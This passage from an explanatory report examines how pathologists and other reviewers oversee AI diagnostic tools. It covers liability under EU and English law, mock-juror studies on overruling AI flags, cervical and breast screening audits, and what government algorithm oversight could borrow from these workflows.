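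The pathologist can therefore overrule the AI, and Article 14 doesn't require a second opinion or a written reason for doing so. It does require two people to verify certain biometric identifications before anyone acts on them, so the legislators considered a two-person check but did not extend it to diagnosis. The article also warns about relying too much on the AI's advice, but not about rejecting correct advice.

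Article 26 requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A hospital that gave pathologists an override button but no time to investigate flags would struggle to show that it had supported them.

The Act as adopted in 2024 would apply these duties to AI in diagnostic devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this until August 2028 at the latest. In December 2025 it proposed moving medical and diagnostic devices to a part of the Act where most of the high-risk requirements, including Article 14, would not apply directly. Hospitals should check the current text before planning around either date.

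In England, two clinical safety standards, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organisations that use their products, require a hazard log and a safety case, overseen by a clinician. Jia and colleagues listed a Gleason score that differs from the pathologist's as a hazard in their safety case for Paige Prostate. Under the standards, a hospital must consider disagreements in advance, but it decides which controls are sufficient. The Royal College of Pathologists' 2018 recommendations on digital pathology mainly concern the move from microscope to screen.

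### Followed or overruled, right or wrong

A patient who sues a pathologist for negligence generally has to prove that the pathologist fell below the standard of a competent colleague and that this caused harm. American law varies by state, but these two elements are central there too. English courts ask whether a responsible body of pathologists would have acted the same way, and whether that practice is logically defensible. Whether the AI was right is evidence about the pathologist's care, but it doesn't decide the case.

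| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Pathologist follows it** | Correct report, so normally no claim | Wrong report. The patient may sue the pathologist or hospital, and possibly the manufacturer |
| **Pathologist overrules it** | Wrong report. The patient may sue, and can point to the AI's warning | Correct report, so normally no claim |

A pathologist who follows a wrong output has little protection from liability if a competent pathologist would have seen the mistake. The American label's instruction to evaluate the whole slide also helps a manufacturer argue that the pathologist should have caught the error.

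In one example from the College's teaching case, a cervical biopsy tool suggests "benign reactive" and the pathologist misses signs of a herpes infection. The College's answer to whether the pathologist can argue that the AI was misleading is "Not necessarily", because infection was not one of the tool's six categories. This answer is less helpful when a tool errs within its intended use, and it is teaching material with no legal force.

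A pathologist who overruled a correct flag may have acted reasonably, even if the decision looks worse in hindsight. Most of Galen's flags are probably false alarms, so a pathologist who looked at the marked area again and found an ordinary benign gland may have done what most colleagues would. One who dismissed the flag without opening the slide would have a much weaker defence.

The patient must also show that the error caused harm. A man may struggle to prove harm from a short delay in diagnosing a Grade Group 1 cancer if it would have been managed with active surveillance, but he has a stronger case if the missed cancer was Grade Group 4. Disputed grades are harder for patients to litigate, because two competent pathologists can grade the same cancer differently.

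The other two combinations also carry some risk. A pathologist who correctly overrules the AI may delay treatment by ordering stains first, and one who follows a correct cancer flag may still get the grade wrong.

In a 2019 article, *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholars Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen argued that American law at the time encouraged doctors to use AI mainly to confirm decisions they would have made anyway, because a doctor who followed standard care was relatively safe from liability even if the AI had recommended something better. They also expected the standard to change as AI spread. If most laboratories came to stain every area the AI flagged, for example, a pathologist who didn't would need a good reason.

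### What mock jurors decided

American juries decide many of the malpractice cases that reach trial, so researchers have tested how lay people judge doctors who use AI. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Michael Bernstein and colleagues gave 1,334 US adults a written account of a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a cancer and whose patient had suffered harm. The researchers randomly varied whether the radiologist had used AI and whether the AI had found the abnormality.

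| Share who sided with the patient | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56% | 65% |
| AI missed it too | 50% | 64% |
| AI flagged it | 73% | 79% |
| AI flagged it, and participants learned how often its flags were false | 49% | 73% |

When a radiologist overruled a correct AI flag, the share of people siding with the patient was 17 percentage points higher for the bleed and 14 points higher for the cancer than when no AI was used. Agreement with a mistaken AI helped the radiologist much less, if at all. The share was 6 points lower for the bleed and 1 point lower for the cancer than with no AI, and both differences could be due to chance.

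Information about false alarms removed the extra blame in the bleed case. In the cancer case it lowered the share by only 6 points, which could again be chance with roughly 130 people in each group. Pathologists using Galen would have a strong statistic only if their laboratory had recorded how many of Galen's flags proved false.

In an earlier experiment on treatment advice, published in 2021 as *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer asked 2,000 US adults to judge a doctor whose decision had harmed a patient. When the AI recommended standard care, accepting its advice reduced the doctor's perceived liability. When it recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice and giving standard care did not reduce it similarly. Lay people thus seemed more tolerant of doctors following unusual AI advice than the legal analysis by Price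 and colleagues would suggest.

The effect found in radiology probably has the same direction in pathology, because in both fields a specialist reads an image that experts can re-examine later, and a jury can easily understand a flag on a missed cancer. The size of the effect may differ, though. A pathologist can often order a stain, so jurors might be harsher on one who dismissed a flag without using an available test, and more lenient about a disputed grade, for which no such test exists.

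The participants also read short summaries and answered alone, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses, see the evidence and deliberate. Many claims settle before trial, and in England judges decide clinical negligence cases without a jury. Neither experiment tested the opposite error in diagnosis, in which a doctor accepts an AI tool's false positive and a patient has unnecessary surgery.

### Stored AI outputs as evidence

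Courts ruled on disputed slide readings long before AI tools were in use. In *Penney v East Kent Health Authority*, women who had developed cancer sued because screeners had reported their earlier cervical smears as negative. Experts disagreed about what the slides showed. The trial judge first decided what they showed, then whether a reasonably careful screener could have reported them as negative, and found for the women. The Court of Appeal upheld the decision in 1999.

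A stored AI output would add another reading, made at the time and without knowledge of the outcome. A patient's lawyer could use it to show that the abnormality was detectable. The defence could reply that the tool also flagged hundreds of benign cases that month. The court would not otherwise see those cases, because patients don't sue over flags that a pathologist correctly dismissed.

A full log can help either side in a lawsuit. If a pathologist locked a correct diagnosis and then changed it after seeing a wrong label, the log would show that the pathologist could recognise the disease. If the pathologist dismissed a flag and recorded "inflamed gland, basal cells visible on IHC", the note would be good evidence of care. A time stamp showing that the slide was open for only four seconds would suggest a lack of care. Routinely ignored alerts are a particular danger. Albert reports that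 doctors at Emory University largely ignored an AI alert for bleeding in the brain because it kept flagging inpatients, many of whom had probably just had surgery. If one ignored alert had been correct, a lawyer could ask why the hospital had kept using the tool in that state.

American law protects some peer review and patient safety material from disclosure, but generally not the original medical record. Hospitals may therefore be unable to keep some disagreement records out of court by treating them as confidential quality reviews. An AI output that the pathologist used to make a diagnosis could be open to disclosure even if the hospital also stored a copy in a quality file.

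The EU AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, while American laboratories must keep tissue slides for at least ten years. A missed cancer may be discovered after the log has been deleted but while the slide still exists. Either side in a dispute could rescan the slide and run the software again, but a newer version, or even the same one, might give a different result, so a rerun would be poor evidence of what the pathologist saw on the screen.

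Patients in the EU may also find it easier to sue manufacturers. A new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence and, if the manufacturer refuses, can presume that the product was defective. The patient wouldn't have to prove negligence, but would still have to link the defect to the harm. The manufacturer may contest that link if the pathologist could have overruled the AI.

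### Does a named decision-maker protect patients?

The College told a congressional subcommittee in February 2026 that AI tools make predictions and pathologists make diagnoses (CAP Today, 2026). Harshwardhan Thaker of the University of Texas Medical Branch in Galveston told Albert that pathologists review every slide, can overrule the AI and "maintain full responsibility for the final diagnosis".

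This arrangement makes sense because the pathologist can see the whole case, knows the patient's history and can order a stain, while a slide-level tool has only the slide. A named person also has a strong reason to check the result, and the patient knows whose judgement to question. In Articulate Pro, adjudication upheld most of the disputed grades, so the pathologists didn't treat the AI's answer as final.

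The objection is that responsibility can fall on someone who has little control over the cause of an error. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for the wider system's failure as a car's crumple zone absorbs an impact. A pathologist usually doesn't choose the alert threshold, the display or the number of cases to report in a day, yet most of the controls in the safety case by Jia and colleagues depend on the pathologist. Pathologists in the Galen reader study seem to have been poor at telling correct flags from false ones, and legal responsibility alone would not help pathologists do this better.

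Fear of blame can also distort decisions. If jurors punish pathologists for dismissing correct flags, the safest course for them is to stain every flagged case. With Galen, that could mean staining more than half of the cases called benign, mostly because of false alarms. Patients would wait longer for their reports, and some might have repeat biopsies they didn't need.

On balance, the case for a named decision-maker is stronger if the hospital also accepts responsibility for that person's working conditions. The pathologist can reasonably be held responsible for ignoring a flag or failing to order a stain that was obviously needed. The laboratory director should be responsible for a poorly validated tool or an unworkable threshold, and the hospital for workloads that leave no time for a second look. English law already spreads part of the financial burden, because an NHS trust normally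 pays damages for its employees' negligence. But a pathologist in England may still face a complaint to the professional regulator over a decision that better staffing would have prevented.

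## What other fields could take from these workflows

A pathologist who disagrees with an AI tool can look at the slide again, ask a colleague and often order a stain. People who review AI outputs in other fields may have none of these options. Six parts of the hospital procedures could be copied, and each works in pathology because of particular circumstances:

| Part | What makes it work in pathology |
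|---|---|
| Independent first judgement | Pathologists can diagnose without AI, and the software can hide its output until they have |
| Written definition of disagreement | The pathologist and the AI answer in the same terms, and clinicians know which differences affect treatment |
| Further test | Tissue remains in the block, and IHC shows proteins that an H&E slide doesn't |
| Named decider | The pathologist has the authority to depart from the AI's answer and the means to investigate |
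| Record | The laboratory keeps the first diagnosis, the AI's output and the final report together |
| Later review | Surgery, a repeat biopsy or follow-up may show which answer was right |

The further test is the hardest part to copy, because it is the only step that supplies new evidence before the decision. Without the test, adjudication produces another opinion, as it did for disputed Gleason grades in the English hospitals. The full procedure is also slow, and the smallest of those hospitals stopped using it after 11 cases.

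Cervical and breast screening programs are good places to test the idea. They had ways of checking one reader against another before today's AI tools, and they can track outcomes for many women whose first result was negative.

### Rechecking negative smears

Most cervical smears are negative, so an abnormality missed by the cytotechnologist who screens them could easily go unnoticed. The US federal rule on cytology (eCFR) requires a second qualified person to review at least 10% of negative cases before the laboratory reports them. The laboratory must select cases at random and include some from women at higher risk.

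The rule covers most of the other parts too. A supervisor confirms every abnormal smear. The laboratory compares serious findings with any later tissue diagnosis and looks for the cause of each discrepancy. If a woman has a high-grade lesion or cancer, the laboratory re-examines her negative smears from the previous five years. It also records every rescreening result and compares each person's performance with the laboratory's overall figures. Nobody may examine more than 100 slides in 24 hours, and supervisors set individual limits based on performance. A similar limit could apply to people who review AI outputs.

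Rescreening, however, misses so many abnormal slides that it overstates the sensitivity of the original screening. Renshaw, Brimo and Auger (2009) report in *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology* that most US laboratories used it to calculate sensitivities well above 95%, while large blinded studies put the true figure at around 80%. In an earlier trial, rescreening had a sensitivity of only 30% when even the mildest abnormalities counted, and 0% at higher thresholds. Rescreeners know that a colleague has already called the slides negative, which probably makes them search less carefully.

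Suppose 1,000 smears are abnormal and the screeners find 800. If the laboratory rescreens every negative smear and catches 30% of the 200 misses, it finds 60 more. It then calculates a sensitivity of 800/860, or 93%, when the true figure is 80%. A company or public agency that checked its AI-assisted decisions with a cursory second look would overestimate their sensitivity in the same way.

One remedy is to test the reviewers. *Technological advances*, a review of the Welsh screening programme, describes laboratories that gave every negative smear a rapid second look instead of fully rescreening 10% of them. At least two of these laboratories mixed in slides known to be positive to see whether the reviewers would catch them.

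Another is to put the quick check first. At McGill University's hospital laboratory in Montreal, Renshaw and colleagues used rapid prescreening on 51,792 smears:

1. One cytotechnologist looks at the slide for about 45 to 90 seconds and records "negative" or "review", without marking the slide.
2. Another screens it fully without knowing the first result.
3. If both call it negative, the laboratory reports it as negative.
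4. If either calls for review, a pathologist makes the final diagnosis.

Because the prescreener also sees the abnormal slides, the laboratory can measure what share of them the quick check catches. If it catches half, the laboratory doubles the number of misses the quick check revealed to estimate the total. This method put the laboratory's sensitivity at 85% in one eight-month period and 88% in the next, with individual cytotechnologists ranging from 64% to 100%. Like the earlier estimate of missed metaplasia in Wales, these figures are too high if both readers tend to miss the same slides. An AI tool running unseen in the background could take the prescreener's place.

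#### Letting a computer choose

In the 1990s, manufacturers offered devices that chose which negative smears to recheck. Patten, Lee and colleagues (1997), in *The AutoPap 300 QC System multicenter clinical trials*, tested one on 14,914 smears at six centres. Patten worked for the manufacturer. The 10% of smears with the highest computer scores contained missed abnormalities at three to five times the rate of a random 10%. But that 10% included only 35% of the known misses, or 52% counting only low-grade lesions and worse. The known misses were those that cytotechnologists found on rescreening, so there may have been others.

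Checking a computer-selected sample finds more errors for the same amount of work, but only a random sample can show how common errors are among all negative results. An organisation that needs both to find errors and to estimate how common they are could divide its checks between the two kinds of sample.

A device that finds missed cases may still read no more accurately than people. *Significant reduction in the rate of false negative cervical smears* reported that a rival device, PAPNET, increased the yield of quality-control rescreening 5.1 times compared with laboratories' past results. But a randomised trial of PAPNET for reading smears, summarised in AAFP's *PAPNET vs. Manual Reading of Pap Smears*, found no significant difference in accuracy from manual reading.

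AutoPap began as a check on human readers. *The impact of digital imaging in the field of cytopathology* reports that its makers changed the algorithm and that the FDA approved it for primary screening in 1998. *Cost‐Effectiveness of Computer‐Assisted Cytology in a Primary hrHPV‐Based Cervical Cancer Screening Programme* describes a later arrangement in which the computer selects 22 fields of view. If all 22 look normal, the technician can skip the rest of the slide. This saves time, but it means nobody has independently judged the whole slide. Other fields that introduce AI as a check on people may well face the same pressure to let the AI judge first. They could decide in advance that people will continue to judge a random sample without it.

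Cervical screening also offers a good model for reviewing decisions once the outcome is known. A pathologist who knows that a woman later developed cancer may see abnormal cells that a careful colleague could reasonably have missed. In the Polish audit *Reasons for truly negative cytology reports*, Macios, Komerska and Nowakowski (2023) examined negative smears from women diagnosed with cancer within the next 42 months. They mixed in two other slides for each one to disguise them. Three pathologists reread the whole set independently, and at least two had to agree. The method needs only stored evidence and expert time, so it would suit many other kinds of decision.

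### Do screening panels dismiss correct AI flags?

In British breast screening, two people read each mammogram. Some centres send only their disagreements to arbitration, while others arbitrate every case in which either reader would recall the woman for more tests. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) tested replacing the second reader with Google's AI. They used old mammograms from 45,602 women at two London centres, with more than three years of follow-up. Twenty-two readers worked in pairs as arbitration panels.

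The follow-up revealed interval cancers, which appeared between screening rounds, and cancers found at the next round. The table shows the share of women recalled. Before arbitration, a woman counted as recalled if either reader recalled her.

| When the cancer was found | Two people, before → after arbitration | Person and AI, before → after arbitration |
|---|---|---|
| At this screening | 100% → 92.6% | 99.1% → 92.3% |
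| Between rounds | 15.4% → 5.9% | 32.4% → 8.8% |
| At the next round | 12.8% → 5.5% | 34.0% → 8.1% |

The AI flagged many cancers that would otherwise have been found months or years later, but the panels dismissed most of those flags. Warren and colleagues conclude that replacing the second reader with AI did not lead to earlier detection once arbitration was included.

The panels were nevertheless right in about 96% of the cases where they overruled the AI (2,307 of 2,400). The AI flagged 3,124 women without cancer whose cases went to arbitration, and the panels overruled it for 2,307 of them. They also overruled it for 93 women who had cancer or later developed it.

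Even among the 93, not all were clear mistakes. The researchers knew where the cancer was in 84 of them. In 36 of those, the AI had marked only the wrong place, so the panel was right to doubt the mark, although recalling the woman might still have led to an earlier diagnosis. In the other 48, the AI had correctly marked at least one cancer, but 20 of these women also had marks elsewhere that could have distracted the panel.

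A cancer can also be unrecognisable even when the AI marks the right place. *How do AI markings on screening mammograms correspond to cancer location?* examined 120 interval cancers in Norway that had received the AI's highest score. In 37 of them (31%), the AI had marked the right place on the earlier mammogram, but reviewers who knew about the cancer still classified that mammogram as normal. Adding more people to a panel would not help much in such cases. Another kind of imaging might help, as IHC does in pathology, but most of the women who had it would not have cancer.

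Simulated arbitration can suggest a much larger benefit from AI than arbitration by real panels. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested the same version of Google's AI on a larger set of mammograms. When the researchers simulated replacing the second reader with the AI, cancer detection rose by 17.7%. With real panels in London, it rose from 7.6 to 7.8 per 1,000 women, which could be due to chance. The populations differed, but other fields could also overestimate AI's benefits if they don't test how people respond to its flags.

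#### Fewer flags, more attention

Two studies of second reads in live breast screening show how differently people can respond to AI flags. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation in Aberdeen that hid the AI's output until the usual readers had decided not to recall a woman. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) examines a "safety net" in Germany that alerted a radiologist who had just called a highly suspicious mammogram normal.

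| | Aberdeen | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened with AI | 10,889 | 260,739 |
| Flags shown after a negative reading | 1,345 (12.4%) | 2,233 (0.9%) |
| Flagged women recalled | 55 (4%) | 541 (24%) |
| Cancers found | 11 | 204 |
| Flags per cancer found | 122 | 11 |

German radiologists initially accepted nearly half of the flags (1,077 of 2,233), probably in part because the software flagged only the most suspicious images. The Aberdeen flags also came later, after two people had read the mammogram, so there were fewer cancers left to find. In Germany, the other radiologist might have found some of the 204 cancers anyway.

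Reviewers in Aberdeen spent 30 seconds or less on 63% of the flags. They usually dismissed a flag because the area hadn't changed since an earlier mammogram (54% of dismissals) or looked benign (30%). These are sensible reasons, but nobody yet knows how many of the 1,290 dismissals were correct. De Vries and colleagues will need three years of follow-up to count the interval cancers. Eisemann and colleagues don't report how many of the rejected German alerts were correct.

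People who read medical images may also treat an AI's opinion differently from a colleague's. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) gave four radiologists mammograms from 220 women, with marks made by either an AI or another radiologist. The odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the AI was the first reader, after adjusting for whether the first reading was right. Most of this difference came from radiologists removing the AI's false marks. Radiologists corrected 19.1% of first-reader errors when they were told whether an AI or a radiologist had made the marks, and 13.6% when they were not.

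The radiologists also dismissed 13 correct AI marks. They dismissed 13 correct first readings in total, so apparently none of these came from a colleague. Their greater suspicion of the AI seems to have done a little harm here, though about two in five of the women had cancer, far more than in real screening.

The strongest evidence on outcomes comes from a workflow that doesn't give every mammogram two independent readings. In a Swedish randomised trial of 105,934 women, radiologists used AI to help find cancers and to decide which mammograms needed one reader and which needed two. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 with standard double reading. The trial showed that screening with AI was not worse on this measure, but the lower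 rate could be due to chance. Sensitivity was significantly higher with AI, at 80.5% against 73.8%, and specificity was the same.

The Swedish programme's results are a good argument against copying pathology's second-read procedure wholesale. The programme got good results by directing human attention to the riskier images, without requiring an unaided reading of every case. But it could establish this only because women's later cancers were detected.

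### Courts and welfare offices

Governments also use algorithms to help decide who receives benefits, which families to investigate for child neglect and which defendants to release before trial. They often require a person to make or review the final decision. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 laws, proposals and other policy documents that call for human oversight. It argues that people generally can't do what the policies expect of them, such as reliably spotting an algorithm's mistakes, and that the policies therefore give false reassurance, which helps agencies adopt poor algorithms and shift the blame for harm onto front-line staff.

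The Galen reader study gives some support to the first flaw, and the second is much the same as the "moral crumple zone" in pathology.

Green wants agencies to justify each algorithm in writing before they use it, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to obtain public approval. Agencies should not use an algorithm that is untrustworthy or violates people's rights, even with a human reviewer. A reader study like those the FDA requires would meet part of Green's requirements, because it tests the person and the software together. A rule that only requires a human to make the final decision copies pathology's named decision-maker but leaves out the parts of the workflow that help that person decide.

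*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the most systematic evidence on whether people improve AI decisions. It combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences with Hedges' *g*, which expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations of the individual results.

| Comparison | Hedges' *g* |
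|---|---|
| Human with AI, against human alone | +0.64 |
| Human with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, when the human alone was better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, when the AI alone was better than the human | −0.54 |

People usually did better with AI than without it, but when the AI was better than the people, the two together usually did worse than the AI alone. In the lung trial by Guo and colleagues, too, pathologists did better with AI than without it, but not as well as the AI's labels alone. AI has improved greatly since the experiments in the meta-analysis, so the last row probably applies to more tasks now.

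Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. They describe one set of experiments that used the same design for two tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time on both. On bird pictures, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. On fake hotel reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. Across their whole meta-analysis, neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference.

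The results measure average performance, so they don't settle whether human oversight is worthwhile. An overseer may be there to catch a rare disaster, hear a person's objections or satisfy the law. Where the law already requires a human decision, the relevant comparison is with a human alone, and the average effect in that comparison was positive. In over 95% of the systems, people made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about workflows in which someone else adjudicates, such as the independent tiebreakers that Berger and colleagues simulated.

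### Where the procedures might transfer

Checking whether someone's income is low enough for a benefit is a promising use for these workflows because each claim is separate and the documents remain available. An official can decide a sample of claims without seeing the algorithm's answers, and the agency can count a disagreement whenever the two reach different decisions on eligibility. The agency can then use payslips or tax records to settle disagreements, as pathologists use the stain, provided the algorithm's answer didn't come from the same faulty records.

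The agency would still have to look for errors in both directions. Appeals are a poor measure of the error rate, because people it wrongly pays rarely appeal and some people it wrongly refuses may give up. The agency would do better to recheck a random sample of all decisions, as cytology laboratories do with negative smears.

These workflows are much less promising for predicting whether a defendant will commit a crime before trial. No document can settle the question on the day of the hearing. If the judge detains the defendant, nobody can later find out whether release would have been safe. A court could therefore compare predictions with outcomes only for the people it released, who are probably not typical of those it detained.

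Some disagreements in government also have no correct answer. Green explains that officials have to treat people consistently while responding to individual circumstances, and that these aims conflict. Two caseworkers may reasonably balance these aims differently, much as two pathologists may reasonably disagree about the grade of a borderline tumour. A panel can make such decisions more consistent but can't prove that they are right.

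A large volume of decisions can make the procedure impractical even where errors can be checked. In the London study, 11.6% of women needed arbitration when AI replaced the second reader. At that rate, a social media platform that used AI to judge a million posts a day would have 116,000 disputes a day. At one minute each, they would fill about 240 eight-hour shifts. Pathologists can usually delay a biopsy report for a few days while they wait for a stain, but a threat or a private photograph could cause harm within minutes of going online, before anyone had settled the dispute. The platform could hide disputed posts until they were reviewed, but that would also suppress many harmless ones.

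An unaided first judgement is also of little use if the reviewer can't do the task. In the hotel review experiment, people were right only 55% of the time. If their errors and the AI's were independent, they would disagree on:

0.73 × 0.45 + 0.27 × 0.55 = 0.477

Disagreements would arise on nearly half of the reviews, and the AI would be right in 69% of those disagreements (0.3285/0.477). Sending all the disputed reviews to people no better at the task would take a lot of work and probably lower accuracy. These people would need outside evidence, such as proof that the guest had stayed at the hotel.

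For AI systems that write text or produce images, a difference between drafts is not a useful definition of disagreement, because two good drafts may have little in common. Vaccaro and colleagues found that combining people and AI worked significantly better for creating content than for making decisions, though the gain in creating content over the better of the two alone (*g* = 0.19) could be due to chance. They suggest giving the AI only the parts of the work that it is clearly better at. Only three of the experiments had fixed such a division in advance, and their average gain (*g* = 0.22) could also be due to chance. A reviewer could still borrow from pathology for the parts of a draft that have checkable answers, for example by looking up a cited court case or running code.
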